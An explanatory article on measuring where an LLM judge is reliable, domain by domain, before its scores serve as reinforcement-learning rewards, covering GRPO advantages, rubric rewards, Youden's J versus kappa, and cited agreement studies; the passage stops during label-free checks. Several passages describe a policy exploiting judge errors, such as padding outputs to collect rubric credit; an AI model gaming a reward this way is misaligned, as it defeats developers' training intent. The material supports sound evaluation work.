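# Mapping where an automated judge is reliable before using it as a training signal

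## What automated judges do in training, and what reliable means

A large language model first learns to predict text, and later stages train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

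In mathematics and programming, a short program can often determine the reward by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. No such program exists for medical advice or poems, and paying people to score every output of a training run would be far too expensive. Developers therefore use another language model, the judge, to score outputs. The judge may be a general-purpose model prompted with grading instructions, a reward model trained on human preferences, or a model that compares an answer with a reference. The broader term "verifier" covers any automatic check that determines a reward, including unit tests.

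*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this division of labour. Simple rules and test cases suit tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the developers prepared rubrics (lists of grading criteria) and used the policy itself as the judge to score the outputs. The policy learned to grade and to answer in the same training.

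A judge's accuracy varies by subject. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the small model GPT-4o-mini with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with that majority on 82.9% of grading criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science. Training optimises whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes, so the judge's average accuracy over all subjects is a poor guide to what the policy will learn in any one of them. The alternative is to divide the tasks into domains, such as medical advice or fiction, and estimate the judge's reliability in each.

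### How a verdict becomes a reward

A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several outputs to the same prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs), and the judge or another verifier scores each of them. The algorithm then computes each output's group-relative advantage, which is its reward compared with the rewards of the rest of the group:

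$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The algorithm makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. If four outputs receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

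A judge that is equally generous to every output does no harm, because the group average rises along with the rewards. The policy learns nothing from a judge that gives every output the same mark. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences, so rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 produce practically the same four advantages as before, even if the judge's preference was nearly random. Some researchers skip this division for a related reason. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all outputs got the same result. Without the division, however, hard prompts with one or two rare successes count for less.

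On open-ended tasks the judge usually works through a rubric written for the particular prompt, in which each criterion carries a weight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compute the reward like this:

$$r(x,o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

The prompt is $x$, the output is $o$, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion met and 0 if not. Undesirable properties get negative weights. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for listing warning signs and −4 for recommending a drug dose. An output that only urges emergency care gets 5 points out of a possible 8, for a reward of 0.625. If it also recommends a dose, the reward falls to 1/8, or 0.125, so the judge's verdict on that one criterion changes the reward by 0.5.

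Mahmoud and colleagues use a variant that gives credit for each bad property an output avoids, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. This choice makes little difference under GRPO, because for any one prompt the two scores differ only in offset and scale, and GRPO's normalisation removes both.

In Zhang and colleagues' usual set-up, the judge sees the conversation and a single criterion, writes a short explanation, and answers true or false. It should answer false if the output misses any part of the criterion. In all eight settings they compared, asking for a rating from 0 to 10 instead produced fewer ties between outputs, so the algorithm had more differences to learn from, but the ratings were not consistently more accurate.

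### Wrong rubrics and wrong verdicts

A policy can also learn the wrong thing from a judge that applies its rubric perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish "verifier failure", where the judge marks a criterion as met when stronger judges say it isn't, from "rubric-design limitations", where strong judges apply the rubric and still favour outputs that look worse when the rubric is set aside. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an output for containing something (a fact, a disclaimer, some formatting) and 8.6% went to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. A policy can earn most of that 90.2% by adding material, whether or not it is true.

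In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) insist on the same separation, because a better judge fixes only the judge's errors. In practice the two overlap. A vague criterion makes wrong verdicts more likely, and no amount of judging skill can settle what the criterion leaves open. The rubric-writing instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) try to prevent this by calling for criteria that a judge can decide one at a time. They also call for rubrics that distinguish between broadly acceptable outputs and give little credit for padding and keyword stuffing. The judge must still apply the rubric, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that moderately sized models often struggle with complex grading instructions. The judge in that paper was trained on the grading task before it supplied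 rewards.

An audit therefore has to specify what its human reviewers decide. If they mark whether each criterion is met, the audit measures the judge's errors. If they mark whether the output is good without using a rubric, it measures the judge and the rubric together, and a bad result won't show which one needs fixing.

### Consistency and validity

In statistics, "reliable" means roughly "repeatable", and this causes much confusion about judges. A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same output again, and valid if that verdict is right. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that always prefers the first of two outputs, which is perfectly consistent even though its verdicts have nothing to do with quality.

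Real judges can be highly consistent and still biased. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 on self-agreement. But when each pair appeared in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen and 62.5% with Gemini, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Checking consistency is still useful, because a judge that gives different verdicts on the same pair can't be right every time. However, high consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are valid.

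Some statistics that seem to measure the judge barely depend on it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computes an internal-consistency coefficient that psychologists use for exams. The coefficient was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors, so it mostly reflected the set of outputs being judged. Computing any proposed statistic on error-free verdicts as well, as that paper does, is an easy way to catch this problem.

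Measuring validity requires a gold label, the verdict that a study treats as correct. It may come from people, a known answer or a stronger judge, and the choice can greatly change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study in which the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The experts disagreed with each other, so there was no single gold label to compare the judge against.

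### Measuring the mistakes

Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each output, and the gold label says whether the output is good or bad. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Youden's index, written J, is the difference:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect judge has J = 1. At J = 0 the judge accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate, and below 0 it accepts bad outputs at a higher rate than good ones. A rubric judge gives many verdicts per output, so auditors either compute J over its verdicts on single criteria or pick a cut-off for the total score.

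Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why this difference, $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, is the useful quantity. If a share $x$ of a model's outputs is good, the judge accepts a share $\text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-x)$. When the good share rises by $\Delta x$, the acceptance rate rises by $J\cdot\Delta x$. With $J = 0.4$, a rise of ten percentage points in the good share raises the acceptance rate by four. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive for GRPO that the sign of $J$ determines whether the policy drifts towards good outputs or bad ones during training.

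Raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the gold label, is the most commonly quoted figure, but it depends heavily on the mix of outputs. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on a set in which 8.3% of outputs violated a safety policy. The first caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless outputs, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has higher raw agreement, 90% to 85%, because most of the outputs are harmless. The first has a higher J (the share of violations caught minus the share of harmless outputs wrongly flagged), 0.61 to 0.49.

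Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree. The chance term $p_e$ is the share on which they would still agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. The correction can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a dataset with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

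Researchers disagree about whether to report kappa or J. Norman and colleagues use kappa as their main measure. Collot and colleagues object that kappa changes with the share of good outputs, and that it was designed to compare two raters, whereas the aim here is to compare a judge with the truth. For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10 has a kappa and a J of 0.85 on 100 good and 100 bad outputs. On 180 good and 20 bad outputs, its kappa falls to about 0.74, while J stays at 0.85. J is the better guide for deciding whether to train on a judge. Kappa remains useful where the gold label is simply another person's opinion.

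Published error figures need checking before conversion. Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for GPT-4o-mini in medicine. These figures and the 82.9% agreement add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. The FPR in the sense used here must therefore be higher than 10.3%.

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Calibration matters for abstention, where the judge gives no verdict when its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of cases that still get a verdict.

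### One judge in three domains

Imagine that a team audits 200 outputs in each of three domains, with gold labels from people.

| Domain | Good / bad outputs | TPR | FPR | Raw agreement | J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code explanation | 100 / 100 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Medical advice | 100 / 100 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Poetry | 180 / 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 82% | 0 | 0 |
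| All three together | 380 / 220 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 81.5% | 0.58 | 0.59 |

In code explanation the judge accepts 95 good outputs and rejects 90 bad ones, so it is right 185 times out of 200. In medical advice it is right 80 + 60 = 140 times. In poetry it accepts 162 of the 180 good poems and 18 of the 20 bad ones, so it is right 162 + 2 = 164 times.

By raw agreement poetry looks clearly better than medicine. But the judge accepts nine poems in ten whether they are good or bad, and its verdict carries no information about which is which. A rubber stamp that accepted every poem would score 90%. Kappa catches the problem, because two raters who each say "good" 90% of the time agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, exactly what the audit found. (With only 20 bad poems, the FPR is a rough estimate.)

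The pooled row has a respectable-looking J of 0.58, which doesn't reveal that a third of the audited outputs came from a domain where the judge is useless. Something similar happens with real judges. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on how safely chatbots respond to users with signs of psychosis. Overall kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but kappa on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

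Measuring calibration would not reveal the poetry judge's problem either. If the judge stated 82% confidence in every verdict, it would be perfectly calibrated and still useless, because confidence helps only when it is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

Even within a single domain, a high J can overstate how useful a judge is for GRPO. Suppose the judge accepts every output to easy prompts, where most outputs are good, and rejects every output to hard ones. Its J over the whole domain could be high, yet all outputs to the same prompt would get the same reward, so every advantage within a group would be zero. An audit for GRPO should therefore include several outputs to the same prompt and check whether the judge can tell them apart.

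In this example, the code explanation reward looks usable and the poetry reward does not. Medicine is harder to decide. The judge's verdicts there carry some information, but it accepts 40 of the 100 bad answers, and some of those may be exploitable errors, meaning mistakes that the policy can learn to trigger for reward. Anyone mapping a judge's reliability has to decide, for each domain, whether to use the reward as it is, give it less weight (reweighting), replace it with a better source such as a stronger judge, or leave it out of training (gating).

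## Comparing judges with human labels, domain by domain

The most direct way to find out where a judge is reliable is to have people and the judge label the same outputs from one domain, then compute how well they agree. Researchers have now done this for medicine, law, fiction, mathematical proofs and several other domains. The agreement scores are hard to compare across studies, because a kappa of 0.6 is poor if the human experts nearly always agree with each other and good if they often disagree.

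### Where the gold labels come from

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five language models' answers to each of 3,800 German medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten rated the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth physician added a vote on any answer where those two produced no majority. The majority of the votes cast became the gold label.

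A design like this makes it possible to estimate the human ceiling, meaning the agreement to expect from a judge that is as good as a typical expert. There are two ways to calculate it, and they give different answers. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. Comparing each physician with the consensus of the others gave 0.709, which is higher because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. The best of the nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. So it looks better than a physician by the first measure and slightly worse by the second. The second comparison is the fair one, since the judge's verdicts were also compared with a consensus. (A judge could in principle be more accurate than the physicians, but agreement with their labels could never show it.)

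Researchers can also handle disagreement by filtering out contested pairs. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts. It includes a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. This filter makes the labels cleaner but removes close calls, which a judge used as a training signal also has to score.

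Help from a model can contaminate human labels. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected human grades for machine-written proofs. Partway through the project, the graders began to see o4-mini's summary of each proof's problems. They reported that the summaries made them faster and more accurate. The summaries could also have made them repeat o4-mini's mistakes, so the researchers compared the graders' agreement with o4-mini before and after the change.

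A useful audit set also needs a fair number of bad outputs. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and nearly all of their ratings were at the top of the scale. Chance alone would produce most of the agreement between such ratings, so their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14. The automated judges matched the human labels 96–98% of the time on whether a given reasoning step occurred, but nearly every step did occur, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have done about as well.

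### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts. The judges compared pairs of outputs from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers with expert preferences, including ties. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. These are kappas for six of the judges, with their ranks among the 21 in brackets:

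| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (8) | 0.31 (18) | 0.75 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. This explanation fits RewardBench, where two answers are possible and chance agreement is about one half. At that rate, GPT-4.1's raw agreement of 90.6% should give a kappa of 0.81, which matches its actual kappa.

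Correcting for chance doesn't explain the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. With the chance rate of one third that the paper assumes there, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the reported values are near 0.48. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner in those pairs. This would be an error in training too, because when a judge prefers one of two equally good outputs, GRPO turns that preference into an advantage.

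The judges' rankings changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench according to the paper's main table, or 14 according to its abstract. Some of this movement is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench were on average less than 0.01 apart in kappa. But Llama's drop in kappa, from 0.47 to 0.28, is large. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46) but improve from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench. A team that chose its judge by MT-Bench would have missed this improvement in recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness.

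The study that found high repeatability alongside strong position bias also measured how often judges changed their verdicts when the two outputs swapped places. The average across 17 judges rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs slightly less often on the harder items. Earlier judges were known to prefer longer answers, but these judges showed almost no such preference, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011.

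All the judges in these results used a single comparison prompt, and the researchers switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so a judge using that reasoning might do better. The benchmarks show that reliability doesn't transfer from one kind of label to another, but they mix subjects, so mapping a judge's reliability by domain requires studies of single domains.

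### Fiction and other subjective writing

Creative writing is one of the harder domains for judges. WritingPreferenceBench contains pairs of texts in eight genres, in English and Chinese. It excludes texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length, leaving pairs that differ in creativity, style and emotional effect. Fourteen prompted language models, all from 2025 or earlier, agreed with the human preference 53.9% of the time on average, and seven reward models averaged 58.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

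In *Beyond Correctness*, the three reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring averaged about 65% across English and Chinese, and one of them was close to chance in Chinese. The abstract's more encouraging figure of 81.8% is the English result of one of these models, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, though two of them have nearly identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error. Reasoning didn't reliably help the prompted judges. OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 48.1% in English, compared with 68.7% for Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason.

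Agreement with people varies widely between genres, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 80% of English poetry pairs and 35% of English script pairs. The percentages suggest that these genres contain only about 25 and 23 pairs. Even so, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on English scripts, and three of them scored 17%. The judges seem to share a preference opposite to the annotators', at least on these few pairs. Like a negative J, accuracy below 50% on pairs means that training would push the policy towards the scripts people like less.

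Newer judges do not do much better on creative writing. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built LongJudgeBench, which includes 526 creative-writing pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. They tested seven models, one of them with and without reasoning. Average accuracy on those pairs was practically the same with a plain prompt (57.7%) as with a rubric (57.8%). Qwen3-32B with reasoning scored highest, at 63.9%, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%.

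Position bias explains part of this weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 62% of the creative pairs when the texts swapped places. It was right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scored 50% on those pairs. Its overall accuracy of 58.4% therefore implies about 72% on the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. Kimi-K2.6 changed its verdict on only 11%, and the same calculation gives about 57%. So DeepSeek-V4-Flash may judge fiction better than its score suggests, while Kimi-K2.6 is consistent but not much more accurate than chance.

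### Checking citations

Citation checking looks much easier, since the judge can read the source. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., 2026) tested eight judges on 624 claims with cited web pages. Each judge made 1,248 decisions, two per claim: whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The researchers had deliberately corrupted about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect.

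GPT-5-mini had the highest kappa on relevance (0.64) and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest on support (0.70), though the differences on support were within the margin of error. Price was a poor guide to quality. The cost per decision varied 49-fold, and some of the cheapest judges were among the best.

Judges with nearly the same kappa made very different mistakes. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini had a kappa of 0.58 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.59. The published error figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 82% of the supported claims and 14% of the unsupported ones, for a J of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 53% and 2%, for a J of 0.51. GPT-5.4-mini separates good citations from bad ones better overall, but a policy trained on its judgments would have many more wrong acceptances to exploit. GPT-OSS-120B would often penalize the policy for citing correctly. Most of the judges were too strict.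 On relevance, all eight passed fewer citations than were relevant under the gold labels, and they rejected at least 86% of the corrupted claims of each type.

These gold labels are weaker than "human-reviewed" suggests, because six language models labelled every case before one person checked their verdicts and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. The two top scorers, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were among those six models. Every judge did worse on the contested relevance decisions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1 (a score combining precision and recall) fell from 0.70 to 0.42. All the claims came from a single long report, though it covered 25 topics.

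### Medicine, law, proofs and research

In the expert domains, agreement depends heavily on how much the judge has to interpret. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sorted medical studies by task. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work such as documentation and information extraction, and 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with each other at only 0.57 to 0.73 on the second group, so the judges were already close to the human ceiling. Medicine is too broad to treat as one domain. The median agreement across the 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* is 0.83, which does not describe either group well.

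Research evaluation shows a similar split. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges scored scientific laws proposed by models on three narrow questions, and their kappas with a panel of five experts were 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. On whole research reports, the results of Chen and colleagues were far worse. Their judges ordered pairs of reports as experts did 64.6% of the time on an existing set of plain-text reports, and 44.6% on a new set that kept its original formatting, tables and figures. On the quality of insight in medical reviews the figure was 49.8%. (A predicted tie counts as wrong unless the experts also had a tie, so guessing would not give exactly 50%.)

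Giving the judge a reference answer or a rubric can make it much more accurate. When Chen and colleagues asked judges whether the final answer of a long chain of reasoning was correct, a reference answer raised accuracy from 55% to 82%. Rubrics raised accuracy on the plain-text research reports from 55% to 71%, but lowered it on the medical reviews.

A reference answer can also mislead a judge. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.65 between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and medical experts. Where they disagreed, the judge tended to rely on wording that overlapped with the reference answer, while the experts looked for clinically relevant errors. Lawyers in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) were likewise stricter than the judge, which accepted legal concepts that were similar to, but different from, the right ones.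 Chen and colleagues describe a 12,000-token answer to a chemistry question in which only a few sentences addressed the problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In all three cases, the judge gave credit to text that only resembled a good answer, and a policy could easily learn to produce such text.

The legal evidence is thin. Four experts reviewed 50 cases for *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, and the judge's kappa with them on the predicted outcome was 0.45. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared judges with one expert on 30 documents and warns that its own agreement scores are unreliable. In the European Court of Human Rights study, GPT-5.5 came closest to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 (1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones). The three judges in that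 study agreed with each other far more than the humans did, so agreement between judges should not be treated as a substitute for human labels.

For proofs, an automated judge can agree with experts on average and still be unreliable on individual solutions or hard problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested an automatic grader on 840 solutions by 14 models. Each model's average grade correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the paper still recommends human checks of individual grades. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that GPT-5 had over 90% accuracy on a standard proof benchmark. On two very hard olympiad problems, however, it accepted 7 of 48 proofs that all had critical errors, a false positive rate of 15%. Giving GPT-5 the correct solution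 or taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this. If the policy rarely solves such problems, most of the proofs that earn a reward will be wrong.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as graders on 48 proofs. The proofs were correct solutions to 2025 US olympiad problems with errors inserted so that each deserved a known number of points out of 7. Two experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76, which counts large differences in points more than small ones. None of the models did as well.

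In the table below, "alpha" is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters.

| Domain and task | Study | Who labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: German exam answers | Philipp and colleagues | Ten physicians | Best kappa 0.69; physicians 0.71 |
| Medicine: Polish exam answers | *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* | Six medical experts | Kappa 0.65 |
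| Medicine: insight in reviews | Chen and colleagues | Experts | Mean accuracy 49.8% |
| Law: human rights reasoning | *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | Three annotators | Best rank correlation 0.33 |
| Law: appeal judgments | *AppellateGen* | Four legal experts | Kappa 0.45 on outcome; rank correlations 0.45–0.77 on quality |
| Law: issues in legal reasoning | *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* | Lawyers | Alpha 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.20 for the 4B version |
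| Proofs: inserted errors | Ospanov and colleagues | Two experts | All 20 models below the experts' 0.76 |
| Proofs: averages per model | *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* | Human experts | Correlation 0.96 (basic), 0.93 (advanced) |
| Research: proposed laws | *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Five experts | Kappa 0.77–0.84; experts 0.62–0.91 |
| Research: long reports | Chen and colleagues | Experts | Mean accuracy 64.6% (plain text), 44.6% (formatted) |
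| Citations: relevance and support | Leung and colleagues | Six models and one person | Best kappa 0.64 and 0.70 |
| Fiction and other creative writing | *Beyond Correctness* | Three trained annotators per text | Mean accuracy 53.9% (prompted), 58.2% (reward models) |
| The same, newer judges | Chen and colleagues | Labels from the row above | Mean accuracy 57.8% |

The rows use different statistics, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Judges come close to experts on narrow questions with a clear standard, and do badly on taste and on the overall quality of long documents. A judge's reliability can vary just as much between criteria within a domain. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites a study of five judges in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends validating a judge separately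 on each criterion.

### Ranking outputs to the same prompt

Most of these studies pool outputs to many different prompts. Under GRPO, however, an output competes only with other outputs to the same prompt. The judge's score can be split into two parts:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Here $S_{x,i}$ is the score of output $i$ to prompt $x$, $\mu_x$ is the average score for that prompt, and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is the difference between the output's score and that average. GRPO subtracts the group average, so only $\varepsilon$ affects the policy. A judge's agreement with human labels across prompts also improves when it gets $\mu$ right, for instance by giving lower scores to answers to hard questions, which tend to be worse.

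In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the gold labels over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the gold labels, so most of the agreement between the two did not help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

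The study then used the judge to pick the best of the four answers and measured the "recovery":

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{judge}} - O_{\text{random}}}{O_{\text{best}} - O_{\text{random}}}$$

The three terms are the average quality of the judge's pick, of a random pick and of the best answer. Suppose the four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74. Recovery is 100% for a judge that always picks the 0.90 answer and zero for one that gives all four the same mark. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

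Ties caused much of GPT-5's poor performance as a judge. It used only about 20 different scores and gave equal marks to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. That test offered only two answers at a time and included some very easy pairs. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring. Ties harm GRPO less than wrong rankings do, because they only reduce how much the policy learns.

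The gap between the two correlations appeared with all five judges in a smaller test on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

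The choice of answers to compare can inflate both the overall correlation and recovery. Adding one deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the good answers apart. In a pilot with 24 prompts where all the answers came from the same model, as they do in GRPO, recovery was only 2.2% even though the overall correlation was 0.70. This result is worrying because the set-up is the closest to training, but 24 prompts are very few, and the pilot's gold labels came from GPT-5.2. For the main test, Landesberg used the scores that came with the dataset as labels and took them as given.

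Landesberg didn't train any models, so the step from picking the best answer to GRPO rests on the arithmetic above. The work still makes the requirements for an audit more specific. The auditor should sample the several outputs per prompt from the policy itself, have people rank them, and report how often the judge agrees with people on outputs for the same prompt and how often it gives ties.

### Fixed outputs and other people's labels

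Nearly all of these studies test the judge on a fixed set of outputs, usually from models other than the one a team wants to train. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.4% raw agreement between GPT-5.4-mini and human annotators on 3,864 rubric items. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5, and the paper limits its conclusion to similar outputs. During training, the policy's outputs shift towards whatever the judge rewards. An exploitable error that is rare in the audit can therefore become common later, and the original agreement figure will not reflect this.

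Similarly, a judge that catches artificial errors, such as a changed date, may still miss the errors that a policy makes naturally. Ospanov and colleagues inserted their own mistakes to control the type and severity, and Leung and colleagues did the same with citations.

Judges may also favour their own outputs. Philipp and colleagues found that four of the five models they could test rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated judges did. If the policy and the judge are the same model, an equal bonus for all of its outputs would cancel out within a GRPO group, but a preference for its most typical outputs would not. Comparisons between models don't separate these two effects.

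Finally, the labellers may not be experts. The annotators in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* were trained for the task, which is different from having a medical qualification. Their labels can show that a judge applies a rubric as a trained reader would, but a clinical error they miss will count as a correct answer. In a domain like medicine, practising specialists should do at least some of the audit, preferably on answers that both the judge and the trained annotators accept, because nobody else would catch a shared mistake.

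## Checks that need no human labels

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, but a team can find many of a judge's faults without them. It can repeat the same call, make changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, build pairs whose right verdict it already knows, or compare several judges. All four tests are cheap enough to run in every domain, though a judge that passes them may still be unreliable.

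### Repeating the same call

The team sends the judge the same prompt and outputs many times and counts the verdicts. The flip rate is the share of calls that don't give the most common verdict:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

If 50 calls give 40 votes for answer A, 8 for answer B and 2 ties, the flip rate is 20%.

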